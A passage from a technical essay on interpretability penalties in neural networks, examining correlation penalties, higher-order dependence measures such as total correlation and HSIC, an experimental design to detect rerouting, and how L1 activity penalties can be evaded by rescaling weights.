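So far the features have been independent, and a correlation penalty has not singled out the readable solution. When the features are correlated, the penalty discourages that solution.

Let a be how formal a text is and b how long its sentences are. Rescale both to have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose their correlation is 0.6. A readable layer would have one neuron for a and another for b, but their squared covariance would then add 0.36 to the penalty. To bring the penalty to zero while neuron 1 still represents a, neuron 2 has to remove the part of b that a predicts. With its variance kept at 1, it becomes

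neuron 2 = (b − 0.6a)/0.8

This neuron measures how long a text's sentences are compared with what the text's formality would suggest. For three texts with the same sentence length, b = 0.6, its value is 0 if the formality a is 1, 0.75 if a = 0, and 1.5 if a = −1. Someone who labels the neuron "long sentences" will therefore often be wrong about its value.

The network could also divide the distortion evenly. The neurons 1.19a − 0.40b and 1.19b − 0.40a are uncorrelated, and each has a correlation of about 0.95 with its main feature. Or it could use the sum and difference of a and b, which are also uncorrelated but represent neither feature on its own. With a small λ, the network may keep some of the correlation despite the penalty. But if the penalty reduces the correlation to zero, the network cannot represent a alone in one neuron and b alone in the other.

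Removing a correlation can still improve accuracy when the correlation is an accident of the training data. Cogswell and colleagues tested this with images of two handwritten digits side by side. In the training images, a left digit from 0 to 4 always came with a right digit from 5 to 9, but the test images had no such pattern. DeCov raised test accuracy from 96.75% to 97.99% on the right digit and from 97.94% to 98.74% on the left. This suggests that decorrelation can protect against a misleading pattern, but it does not show that separate neurons represented the left and right digits.

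The largest relevant experiment used variational autoencoders (VAEs). These networks compress an image into a short list of numbers, its latents, and reconstruct the image from them. Researchers often add terms to the loss that encourage the latents to be independent, hoping each will represent one property of the image. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 such models to test what happens when these properties are correlated in the training data.

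In one dataset, they made larger objects more likely to appear at certain viewing angles and trained 180 models for each strength of correlation (six methods, each with six settings and five random seeds). They calculated an entanglement score for every pair of properties. The score is higher when the same latents are informative about both properties. The spread σ in the table measures how far the data could deviate from a perfect linear relation, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation.

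| | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Median of the other pairs | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The correlated pair became harder to separate as the correlation grew, while the other pairs hardly changed. This happened in all five datasets and with all six methods, although the effect was much weaker in two of the datasets. Under strong correlation, one latent typically followed the direction in which size and angle increased together, and another followed the direction in which one increased as the other decreased. These correspond to the sum and difference in the example above.

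Träuble and colleagues also prove that if a model assumes independent latents but the true properties are dependent, then under mild conditions it can match the data perfectly only by entangling the properties. With one latent per property, such a model would generate large and small objects in the same proportions at every angle, and so would produce combinations of size and angle that the data rarely or never contain.

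In their results, standard disentanglement scores, which average over all properties, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew. The team saw the problem only when they looked at the correlated pair separately. An average over all neurons could hide a similar effect in a network trained with a correlation penalty.

Additional information about the properties did help. With labels for 100 images, a simple correction after training reduced the entanglement score at σ = 0.2 from 0.38 to 0.17. Training on pairs of images that differed in one property, without specifying which, often gave a perfect disentanglement score. A correlation penalty doesn't use such information. The ten latents of an image autoencoder are very different from the neurons of a language model, but nothing about language models makes correlated features easier for the penalty to handle.

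### A comparison of penalties on children's stories

The essay *Training for Interpretability* (2026) reports an experiment that tests a correlation penalty in a language model and measures how specific the neurons are. It presents the experiment as a follow-up to the prediction in *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* that such penalties would counter superposition directly.

The author trained small transformers in the style of GPT-2, with six layers, a hidden size of 384 and about 30 million parameters, of which about 10.6 million were outside the token embeddings. The data were TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Every model trained for 50,000 steps with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.0003. There were 11 versions:

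- an ordinary model as the baseline;
- a penalty on correlation between neurons' activations, with λ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1;
- a penalty on the entropy of each neuron's activations across categories of context, with the same three values;
- an L1 penalty on activations, with λ = 0.001 and 0.01;
- a TopK rule that keeps only the most active 10% or 25% of neurons in each layer.

The main measure of polysemanticity was again the entropy of a neuron's activations across categories of context. As a check, the author picked 20 neurons at random from each version, read the ten examples that activated each most strongly, and judged whether the neuron was clearly monosemantic. The table lists the settings with the fullest results. All changes are approximate and relative to the baseline.

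| Version | Perplexity | Change in polysemanticity | Judged monosemantic | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 19.8 | – | 5 of 20 | 85% of neurons active per input |
| Correlation penalty, λ = 0.01 | +1.5 | +15% | 4 of 20 | correlation down 40% |
| Entropy penalty, λ = 0.001 | +0.5 | −20% | 7 of 20 | activation sparsity up 5% |
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.001 | +3 | −5% | not reported | 60% of neurons active per input |
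| TopK, 10% | +0.7 | −30% | 9 of 20 | 35% of neurons dead |

The correlation penalty reduced correlation between neurons, but the neurons became less specific. It also lowered accuracy more than the entropy penalty or TopK, both of which reduced polysemanticity.

The other penalties were sensitive to their settings. Raising the entropy penalty's λ to 0.01 made the model considerably less accurate without a matching gain. At 0.1, the model largely collapsed, and polysemanticity rose. The author thinks the L1 penalty mostly made all activations smaller instead of making neurons more selective. Keeping 25% of neurons with TopK gave results between those of the baseline and the 10% version.

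TopK had the best scores, but not on every measure. The author also trained SAEs on the finished models. The SAEs for the 10% TopK model needed fewer active entries than those for the baseline, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The author suggests that forcing most neurons to zero may leave features mixed in the neurons that remain active.

The essay uses superposition to explain the correlation penalty's result. The penalty stops neurons from overlapping, but the network still has more features than neurons, so each neuron has to represent several. This explains why polysemanticity stayed high, but not why it rose. The algebra above suggests a possible reason for the rise. Features in children's stories are often correlated, so removing the correlation between their neurons would force some of those neurons to mix features.

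Part of the 15% increase in entropy might also come from how coarse the measure's categories are, rather than from a loss of meaning. If many neurons respond only to dialogue, they are all silent elsewhere, so their activations tend to be correlated even if each responds to a different aspect of dialogue. A correlation penalty discourages this and may spread the neurons over more categories, which raises their entropy. The entropy penalty's 20% improvement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because that penalty trains directly on something very close to the main measure.

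The manual check adds little evidence. The correlation penalty and the baseline differ by one neuron in 20. Even the largest gap, 9 neurons against 5, could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.32, Fisher's exact test). The author also read only the strongest activations, where polysemanticity is easiest to miss.

This is one author's small study, published as an essay, and nobody appears to have replicated it. Each version was trained once, and there was no loss-matched baseline. The essay gives no formula for its correlation penalty and reports few results for the other values of λ. The finding that neurons can become less correlated without becoming more specific agrees with the algebra, so I trust it more than the exact size of the increase.

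### The case for decorrelation

In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue for encouraging monosemanticity and propose decorrelation as a way to do so. They were responding to Wang and colleagues (2024), who had argued that reducing monosemanticity improves a model's performance.

They added a penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fine-tunes a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The penalty is

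‖zzᵀ − I‖²

where z holds normalised activations from an MLP, I is the identity matrix, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared entries. It is zero when all the off-diagonal entries of zzᵀ are zero and all the diagonal ones are 1. The team gave it a weight of 0.0001, applied it to one layer at a time, and called the combined method DecPO.

DecPO usually improved the behaviour the fine-tuning was meant to teach. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-3.5 judged successful on three tasks: continuing a toxic prompt harmlessly, reframing negative thoughts, and not simply agreeing with the user.

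| Model | Task | DPO | DPO with L1 penalty | DecPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Toxicity | 44.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| | Reframing | 45.6 | 47.8 | 53.3 |
| | Sycophancy | 11.1 | 13.3 | 22.2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Toxicity | 30.0 | 28.0 | 43.0 |
| | Reframing | 69.5 | 62.8 | 75.8 |
| | Sycophancy | 68.0 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Toxicity | 56.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 |
| | Reframing | 78.3 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
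| | Sycophancy | 13.3 | 11.1 | 17.8 |

The evidence that neurons became more monosemantic is much less direct. DecPO increased the variance across the entries of the MLP's output in deeper layers, which Yan and colleagues interpret as greater activation sparsity. But scaling up every activation would also increase this variance. They also translated the most prominent MLP dimensions into tokens. After training on the toxicity data, the last layer gave words such as "killed", "attacked" and "injured". They show no comparable list for a model trained without the penalty, so the words may reflect the fine-tuning data and the layer's closeness to the output.

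Yan and colleagues also measure decorrelation differently from DeCov, which compares pairs of neurons across many inputs. They use 1 minus the cosine similarity (the similarity in direction) between the vectors of neuron activations that two inputs produce. If one input gives two neurons the activations (1, 1) and another gives them (1, −1), the cosine similarity is zero and the inputs count as fully decorrelated, yet both neurons respond to both inputs. Negative values are possible here because the Llama activations are measured before the nonlinear gate. One measure can also change without the other. Adding the same positive constant to every activation usually makes inputs more similar in direction but leaves the covariance between neurons unchanged.

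Yan and colleagues justify their measure with a linear model, in which a matrix W holds one direction per feature. If no features overlap, WᵀW is diagonal, and inputs with different features get uncorrelated activations. The converse does not follow from this alone. Rotating all the directions replaces W with RW but leaves WᵀW unchanged, because RᵀR = I. The argument therefore connects decorrelation to less superposition, but it cannot show whether the features line up with individual neurons.

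This difference in measures may explain much of the disagreement with the TinyStories experiment. Only that experiment scored neurons by how many kinds of context they responded to. DecPO could make inputs easier to tell apart, and improve the model's answers, without making any neuron more specific. The TinyStories penalty also acted from the start of training, while the neurons were forming, whereas DecPO made small adjustments to a model whose neurons had already formed.

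The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the proposal that feature decorrelation is an effective indicator of monosemanticity, while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, regard whether to encourage monosemanticity as unsettled. A useful test would be to fine-tune the same model with each kind of penalty and with neither, then score the same neurons in all three versions. If only the similarity between inputs changed, the gains from DecPO would be a reason to use it for fine-tuning, but not for making neurons readable.

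## Dependence that a correlation penalty cannot see

As the colour example showed, two neurons with zero correlation can still depend on each other. Statistical dependence between neurons that their pairwise correlations do not show is called higher-order dependence. A network trained with a correlation penalty could use it to keep the same information in several neurons, or to keep mixing features. If penalised networks do this, low correlation is poor evidence that they have become easier to interpret.

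### Three uncorrelated examples

Suppose one neuron represents the sentiment of a text as x, which is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and another represents x², which is 1 if the text is emotional at all. The first neuron's value determines the second's. But x and the product x · x² = x³ both average zero, because their negative values cancel their positive ones, so the covariance of the two neurons is zero. The same is true for any distribution of x that is symmetric about zero and has finite moments. Adding a bias of 1 to the first neuron would keep it from going negative, as ReLU requires, without changing the covariance.

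Now let a and b be independent features, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Rotating them as before gives u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

| a | b | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The neurons are again uncorrelated, yet u is zero exactly when v is not.

In the last example, two neurons are independent random bits and a third is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1. Knowing one bit does not help predict the XOR, so every pair of neurons is independent, but any two neurons determine the third. *Measuring Dependence with Matrix-based Entropy Functional* (Yu, Alesiani and colleagues, 2021) uses the XOR to show why measures that compare two variables at a time can lead to wrong conclusions.

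### Total correlation

Total correlation, which Watanabe introduced in 1960, covers all three examples. For neurons z₁, …, z_d it is

TC = H(z₁) + … + H(z_d) − H(z₁, …, z_d)

where H(zᵢ) is the entropy of one neuron's values and the last term is the entropy of all the values taken together. (The entropy here is over a neuron's possible values, not over categories of text.) Total correlation is zero only if the neurons are mutually independent, which means that the probability of every combination of values is the product of the separate probabilities.

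In the XOR example, each of the three neurons has an entropy of 1 bit. Together they have four equally likely combinations of values, so their joint entropy is 2 bits. The total correlation is therefore 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

| Neurons | Correlations | Every pair independent? | Total correlation (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | yes | 0 |
| u and v | 0 | no | 1 |
| x and x² | 0 | no | 0.92 |
| two bits and their XOR | 0 | yes | 1 |

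Total correlation distinguishes the readable pair a and b from the mixed pair u and v, which a covariance penalty cannot do. But it does not measure readability. A person could easily understand one neuron for sentiment and another for emotional texts, even though their total correlation is 0.92 bits.

Correlation is a complete measure of dependence only when the neurons are jointly Gaussian, because their means and covariances then determine the whole distribution. If the covariances are zero, the joint density is the product of the individual neurons' densities, so the neurons are independent. For two such neurons with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), which is zero when ρ is zero.

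Two uncorrelated neurons can still be dependent even if each is normally distributed on its own. Suppose one neuron's activation x is normal with mean zero, and another's equals x or −x depending on a fair coin toss. Both are normal and they are uncorrelated, but they always have the same absolute value. Activations after ReLU are usually not even normal individually, because many of them are exactly zero.

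### Penalties on more than correlation

In *Higher Order Statistical Decorrelation without Information Loss*, Deco and Brauer (1994) strengthened the covariance penalty by adding products of three and four activations. After subtracting each neuron's average, they required the average of zᵢzⱼzₖ to be zero unless all three factors come from the same neuron. They also required the average of zᵢ²zⱼ² to equal the average of zᵢ² times the average of zⱼ², and set similar conditions on other products of four. Their loss is a weighted sum of the squared violations.

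All three examples violate these conditions. Once their averages are subtracted, the two bits and their XOR always have a product of −1/8. The average of u²v² is 0, while the product of the averages of u² and v² is 1. For the sentiment pair, the average of x² times the centred second neuron is 2/9.

A network could also meet every condition by making its outputs constant. Deco and Brauer prevent this by using invertible layers, which lose no information. They tested their method only in two dimensions. In one experiment, the input points lay along a noisy curve, and after 20,000 training steps a single output was enough to describe the position on the curve. The method is hard to scale because a layer of 1,536 neurons has about 230 billion sets of four. It can also miss higher-order dependence, such as a fifth bit that records whether the sum of four random bits is odd.

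Another approach uses the fact that two variables are independent exactly when all bounded continuous functions of them are uncorrelated. For example, |x| and x² are correlated even though x and x² are not. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) covers a very large set of such functions without computing them one by one. Sepanj, Ghojogh and Fieguth (2025), in *Self-Supervised Learning Using Nonlinear Dependence*, use it as part of a training loss. With N examples, the estimate is

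HSIC = trace(K H L H)/(N − 1)²

where K contains the similarity of every two examples according to the first neuron's values, and L the same for the second neuron. The matrix H subtracts averages, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. HSIC is large when examples with similar values of one neuron also tend to have similar values of the other. With a suitable similarity function, such as a Gaussian curve, its true value is zero only if the neurons are independent. It compares only two variables, however, so applying it to each pair would miss the XOR. Yu and colleagues offer a trainable version of total correlation for many variables, but its cost grows with the cube of the number of examples.

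In 1992 Schmidhuber proposed predictability minimisation, which turns the problem into a contest between networks. One predictor per neuron learns to estimate that neuron's activation from all the others, while the main network learns to make the estimates inaccurate. De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Dependence Minimization*, give a modern version:

1. Compute the main network's outputs z on a batch and rescale each one to mean 0 and variance 1.
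2. For each output, use a small network to predict it from all the other outputs. Update the predictors to reduce their squared error, and repeat these first two steps k times with new batches.
3. On another batch, update the main network to increase the predictors' error.

The main network minimises

task loss + λ × (1 − average squared prediction error)

A predictor that has learned nothing useful can always predict 0, the average, which gives an error of 1, so the penalty is zero when no predictor can do better than that. Without the rescaling, the main network could increase the error just by enlarging its outputs. When the team removed the rescaling and every other limit on the error, the average length of the output vector grew to 584.

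An artificial example shows what the method adds to decorrelation. De Plaen and colleagues constructed three uncorrelated measurements from two independent quantities, v₁ and v₂. The measurements were 5v₁, 3cos(2πv₁/√3) and v₂, in order of decreasing variance. Principal component analysis, which keeps the uncorrelated directions with the most variance, selected the first two and lost v₂. A linear network trained with the new penalty and nonlinear predictors kept 5v₁ and v₂. The distance correlation between the two outputs, which is zero only for independent variables, was about 0.25 for principal component analysis and 0.008 for the network.

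The penalty still misses some dependence, because predictors trained on squared error learn only the average of their target given their input. In the earlier example, when neuron v is zero, neuron u is 1.41 or −1.41 with equal probability, so the best prediction of u is 0. When v is not zero, u is 0. The predictor should therefore always output 0, which gives a rescaled error of 1 and a penalty of zero, although u and v are dependent. It would need to predict u² to detect the dependence. At least for these features, even this stronger penalty permits the rotation that the covariance penalty failed to prevent.

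The benefits for real tasks were uneven. De Plaen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the shapes of 3D objects in artificial images, then tested whether its outputs also distinguished texture, colour and the number of objects, with ten classes for each. The table gives percentage accuracy and the average squared distance correlation, a measure of dependence.

| Training | Texture | Colour | Number | Dependence |
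|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 25.0 | 16.4 | 36.1 | 0.409 |
| Penalty with a margin | 83.7 | 100.0 | 39.6 | 0.067 |
| Full penalty | 21.2 | 16.9 | 22.1 | 0.009 |

In the margin version, training no longer raises the prediction error once it reaches 0.4. The margin is there because useful features may be dependent in the data, as colour and shape are in a dataset of red squares, green triangles and blue triangles. The margin version retained much more information than the ordinary classifier, but the most independent outputs were no better than the ordinary ones. The two versions also differ in how they rescale the outputs and measure the error, so the margin may not explain the whole difference.

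Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, found a related difficulty in self-supervised learning, which trains image networks without labels by making their outputs similar for altered copies of the same image. They hid a random half of each output vector and penalised the network if a predictor could fill it in. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.7% without the penalty, 92.7% with a linear predictor solved exactly, and 90.4% and 86.7% with one-layer and three-layer predictors trained step by step. Predictors with several layers can detect more kinds of redundancy, but they removed less of it in practice, so a theoretically stronger penalty may work less well in training.

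### A covariance penalty behind a nonlinear layer

An ordinary covariance penalty can detect nonlinear dependence if it acts on nonlinear functions of the neurons. In the sentiment pair, x and x² have zero covariance, but ReLU(x) and x² have a covariance of 1/9, so a penalty that included ReLU(x) would discourage this dependence.

*Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations* (Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) uses this idea to explain why some self-supervised methods work. Methods such as VICReg and Barlow Twins penalise correlation at the output of an extra network, the projector, which researchers discard after training. If the projector applies many random nonlinear functions to each of its inputs separately, the sum of squared covariances between functions of different inputs estimates HSIC for pairs of inputs. Mialon and colleagues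 extend the argument to projectors that also mix their inputs, provided their weights are random and their layers are wide enough. The penalty must also keep the variances from shrinking to zero, because constant inputs are also independent.

They tested this with independent component analysis (ICA), which recovers independent sources from mixtures, such as individual voices from recordings of overlapping speech. The table gives the correlation between recovered and true sources. In the nonlinear mixtures, a nonlinear function distorted each mixed signal. FastICA is a standard method for linear mixtures, and Anica trains networks against each other to make the outputs mutually independent.

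| Method | Linear, artificial | Linear, audio | Nonlinear, artificial | Nonlinear, audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decorrelation alone | 0.807 | 0.988 | 0.798 | 0.905 |
| Covariance penalty behind a random projector | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.847 | 0.871 |
| FastICA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.899 |
| Anica | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.993 |

Applying the penalty to the output of a random projector recovered almost all of the original signals from linear mixtures. On the artificial data, it recovered far more than decorrelation alone. This is good evidence that the penalty can enforce pairwise independence when used this way. Pairwise independence is generally enough to separate linear mixtures but not nonlinear ones, and the method did poorly on nonlinear mixtures.

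When Mialon and colleagues trained the projector instead of keeping it random, the method no longer recovered the sources. A result in *Deciphering Barlow Twins* (Hansen, Jahrens and Martinetz, 2025) helps to explain why. They prove that a single trained linear layer can remove the correlations from a network's outputs even if all the earlier weights are random, as long as the outputs vary in every direction. The correlations they study are between outputs for two altered copies of an image, before dividing by the standard deviations. A trained projector can therefore remove the correlations without any change to the layers before it.

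A penalty applied directly to a language model's neurons has no projector. The proof does not apply even if the penalty covers several layers, because the later layers compute nonlinear functions of the earlier ones using trained weights. A researcher could attach a fixed random projector to an MLP layer during training and penalise covariance at the projector's output. This would discourage more kinds of dependence than the usual penalty without needing a network of predictors.

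### Would full independence be enough?

If the observed signals are invertible weighted sums of independent features, at most one of which is Gaussian, then making the outputs independent recovers those features, apart from their order and scale. For example, rotating the pair a and b, which are always 1 or −1, by 45 degrees gives the dependent neurons u and v, so independence distinguishes the original pair from the rotated one. But independent Gaussian features with equal variance stay independent under every rotation, so independence cannot be used to identify the original features.

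Language models do not meet these conditions. Their layers are nonlinear, and the earlier doubts about applying Plumbley's theorem to them hold here too. Independent neurons are also uncorrelated, so a penalty on all dependence would distort correlated features in the same way a correlation penalty does.

The nonlinear case is difficult even when the features themselves are independent. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that for any set of independent continuous features, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every output depends on every feature but the outputs have exactly the same distribution as before. For two features spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can construct such a mixture in three steps:

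1. Convert each feature to a normal variable by matching percentiles, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes about 1.96.
2. Rotate the two normal variables by 45 degrees, which keeps them independent.
3. Convert each result back to a number between 0 and 1.

The outputs are again independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both features. No penalty that uses only the distribution of the outputs can distinguish them from the originals. The task can still be possible in practice despite the theorem, because the structure of the network or the data may favour one version. De Plaen and colleagues mention several assumptions that make the features identifiable, such as data whose statistics change over time in a suitable way.

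A feature can be undetectable in each of two independent neurons and still be recoverable from the pair. Let y be a feature that is present in half of all texts, and let r be an unrelated random bit. One neuron has activation n₁ = r, and another has activation n₂ = r XOR y. The two neurons are independent of each other, and each alone is independent of y, so sorting texts by either neuron's activation would not reveal the feature. The next layer could still recover it exactly with two ReLU neurons, since y = ReLU(n₁ − n₂) + ReLU(n₂ − n₁). Nothing suggests that networks commonly do this, but a total correlation of zero does not rule it out.

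Locatello and colleagues also tested independence in practice by training more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven image datasets. They used six methods that encourage independent latents, with six penalty strengths for each and 50 random seeds. How well the latents separated the true properties of the images seemed to depend more on the random seed and penalty strength than on the method. The team found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for those properties. Encouraging independence was therefore not enough to produce readable latents, even in small models of simple images.

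### Does a penalty push information into higher-order dependence?

Three claims about correlation penalties are easy to confuse, and the evidence for them differs greatly. The first is that higher-order dependence remains after training. The second, called rerouting here, is that the penalty leads the network to move information into such dependence. The third is that rerouting makes the network harder to interpret.

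There is good evidence that some dependence remains when training removes only linear dependence. De Plaen and colleagues trained one image network against linear predictors and another against nonlinear ones. The average absolute correlation between outputs ended near 0.01 in both (0.0107 and 0.0088). But the average squared distance correlation between each output and the rest was about five times as high with linear predictors (0.0029) as with nonlinear ones (0.00057), though both values are small.

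Mialon and colleagues applied an HSIC test to pairs drawn from small groups of features in networks trained on ImageNet. The pairs that passed as independent made up 38% for Barlow Twins, 34% for VICReg and 33% for an ordinary supervised classifier. Most pairs were dependent with or without a covariance penalty. However, the test used features from before the projector, so it does not show how much dependence remained in the projector's output, where the penalty acted.

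Rerouting has much weaker support, because showing it requires comparing networks trained with and without the penalty. The closest evidence comes from Locatello and colleagues. The encoder of a variational autoencoder gives each latent a mean and a variance, and training samples a value from that distribution. Most of the methods they tested penalise dependence among the sampled values, but researchers normally use the means as the representation. As the penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the sampled values generally fell, while that of the means generally rose.

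Noise can produce this difference. Suppose the means of two latents are always equal and have a variance of 0.01, and sampling adds independent noise with a variance of 1 to each. The means have a correlation of 1, but the samples have a correlation of 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01. The penalty on the samples would be close to zero, although the means are completely redundant.

This shows that dependence can increase in a quantity close to the penalised one. The team calculated total correlation by fitting a Gaussian, which captures only ordinary correlations, so this is not quite rerouting. But they saw largely the same pattern in pairwise mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence. One method that directly penalised covariance among the means kept their total correlation low. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) reports more cautiously that the total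 correlation of the means does not necessarily decrease as the penalty grows.

Other results give some reason to doubt that rerouting is common. In many image networks, Zollikofer and colleagues measured how well linear and nonlinear models could predict each feature from the others. The two scores had a correlation of 0.94 across networks. If rerouting were widespread, nonlinear dependence might instead grow as linear dependence fell. This is only weak evidence, because a nonlinear model can also use linear relationships, so the scores would tend to rise and fall together anyway. In a self-supervised test by De Plaen and colleagues, the covariance-based method VICReg ended with less dependence than their own method (0.035 against 0.081), even though VICReg's penalty measures only correlation.

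All of these experiments use images, audio or artificial data, so none directly tests rerouting in a language model. Zollikofer and colleagues list text as future work. In the TinyStories experiment, neurons became less correlated and less specific. Rerouting might explain this, but so could the mixing of correlated features.

The claim about readability has the least evidence. None of these experiments measured how easily a person could understand individual neurons, and De Plaen and colleagues leave interpretability to future work. In the examples, dependent neurons can be hard to read, like u and v, or easy to read, like the sentiment neurons. Higher-order dependence could also make circuits harder to trace if a later neuron responds only to particular combinations of inputs, as with XOR, because changing one input at a time may then be misleading.

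### An experiment that would detect rerouting

The procedure of Zollikofer and colleagues could be adapted to language models. They rescaled every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, then trained a linear model and a small neural network to predict each of 102 sampled features from the other 511. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. For each predicted feature, L is 1 minus the linear model's squared error, and N is 1 minus the neural network's. A score of 0 means that a model does no better than predicting the average, and 1 means perfect prediction. The gap N − L measures how much the neural network improves on the linear model.

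The linear model is necessary because an average correlation can be misleadingly small. Zollikofer and colleagues give an example with 101 neurons, where 100 are independent and the other is their sum divided by 10. The average absolute correlation over all pairs is about 0.002, yet a linear model can predict any neuron perfectly from the other 100, so L is 1.

For a language model, the experiment could run as follows:

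1. Train networks with several values of λ, along with loss-matched ordinary networks of the same width, using several random seeds for each.
2. Record the activations in the penalised layer on new texts. Keep each text entirely in the training part or the test part, because neighbouring tokens resemble one another.
3. Fit the linear model for each sampled neuron, then train the nonlinear model to predict the error that remains. This makes it less likely that N will fall below L because of poor training.
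4. Repeat the predictions for each neuron's squared distance from its average, and for whether it is active. Otherwise the test would miss neurons like u and v.
5. Shuffle each neuron's activations separately across tokens and run the test again. The scores should be close to zero, and any higher score indicates a fault in the procedure.

Another control distinguishes rerouting from dependence that was already there. If a linear model predicts a neuron almost perfectly, a nonlinear model has little left to explain, so a penalty that removes the linear part could widen the gap without creating new dependence. To check this, the researcher can take activations from the ordinary network, apply a fixed linear transformation that removes their correlations while changing the neurons as little as possible, and measure the gap again. This estimates how much nonlinear dependence appears when correlations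 are removed without further training.

| Linear score L under the penalty | Gap N − L under the penalty | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| falls | no larger than in the ordinary network | no sign of rerouting |
| falls | larger than in the ordinary network, but not than in its decorrelated copy | the penalty exposed existing dependence |
| falls | larger than in both, and grows with λ | rerouting |
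| does not fall | any size | the penalty did not remove linear dependence |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 0.50 and N is 0.60 in the ordinary network, and that the decorrelated copy has a gap of 0.15. If the penalised network has L = 0.10 and N = 0.20, the gap is still 0.10 and the penalty has removed dependence. If it has L = 0.10 and N = 0.55, the gap is 0.45, and the nonlinear model still captures most of what the linear model lost. That would count as rerouting if the pattern held across seeds and the difference was clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

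The researcher could also use the same networks to test the claim about readability. This would mean scoring the sampled neurons with measures not used in training, then checking whether readability fell most in the layers and networks where the gap grew most. If the gap grew but readability did not change, rerouting would be real but matter less for interpretability.

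## Penalising the size of activations

A correlation penalty compares neurons with one another, so a network can still rotate its features. An activity penalty applies to each neuron separately, so some rotations give a higher penalty than others, which could align features with individual neurons. But the network can also lower this penalty by shrinking its activations while keeping the same neurons active.

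### The L1 penalty and its gradient

The most common activity penalty is the L1 penalty. For N examples, where hᵢⁿ is the activation of neuron i on example n, it is

L1 = (1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ |hᵢⁿ|

Activations are never negative after ReLU, so the L1 penalty is the average total activation of the layer. As with weights, an L1 penalty pushes large and small activations toward zero equally hard, while a squared penalty pushes less as they approach zero.

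For example, suppose a single activation h has a task loss of ½(h − t)², which is lowest at h = t. Adding the penalty λh and setting the derivative, h − t + λ, to zero gives h = t − λ. If t is smaller than λ, the best value is 0, because ReLU outputs can't be negative. For λ = 0.3, the table compares this result with a squared penalty, ½λh², for which the best value is t/(1 + λ).

| Value the task prefers | With L1 penalty | With squared penalty |
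|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 |

The L1 penalty sets the smallest activation to exactly zero, but it also shrinks the others by 0.3. These effects have the same cause, so a researcher who uses the penalty gets both.

In a real network, training changes the activations only through the weights and biases. The gradient of the L1 penalty with respect to a neuron's bias is λ times the fraction of examples on which the neuron is active. The penalty therefore lowers the biases of the most frequently active neurons fastest, and a neuron outputs exactly zero on any example where its weighted sum, including the bias, drops below zero. If the bias falls so far that the neuron is inactive on every example, its weights and bias receive no gradient from either the penalty or the task loss, and the neuron is dead.

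L1 sums the absolute values of the activations rather than counting active neurons, so ten activations of 0.1 receive the same penalty as one activation of 1. However, L1 does penalise spreading a signal of fixed Euclidean length across neurons. The activations (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same length, but the first has a penalty of 1 and the second about 1.41. Spreading a signal evenly over k neurons gives √k times the penalty of keeping it in one neuron.

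### The rescaling escape

With ReLU, a network can lower the L1 penalty without changing anything it computes. Take a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v. Multiply w and b by a positive number α below 1, and multiply v by 1/α. Since ReLU(αs) = α ReLU(s), the activation becomes αh, and the neuron's contribution to the next layer is

(v/α) × αh = vh

as before. The penalty on the neuron has fallen by the factor α. With α = 0.1, an activation of 3 becomes 0.3, an outgoing weight of 0.5 becomes 5, and the neuron is active on exactly the same inputs. If nothing limits the weights, α can go as close to zero as training takes it, so the combined loss has no minimum. In the TinyStories experiment, the L1 penalty seems to have shrunk activations in general more than it made neurons selective.

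A network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and enlarging the next layer's weights to compensate. This preserves the output exactly for ReLU, but only approximately for smooth functions such as GELU, which many transformers use. It is also exact in gated MLPs, where each activation is a product of two terms and the network can shrink the linear one.

Weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, makes the escape expensive because the outgoing weights have to grow. Suppose w and v each have length 1, the bias is zero, the average activation is 1 and λ is 0.1. If weight decay adds 0.01 times the squared lengths, the cost of the rescaled neuron is

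0.1α + 0.01(α² + 1/α²)

This is lowest at α ≈ 0.56, so the network can still cut the L1 term by 44% without changing its output. With weight decay ten times weaker, the best α is about 0.27. Weight decay therefore limits this rescaling but doesn't prevent it, and two experiments with the same λ but different weight decay apply different amounts of pressure towards sparsity.

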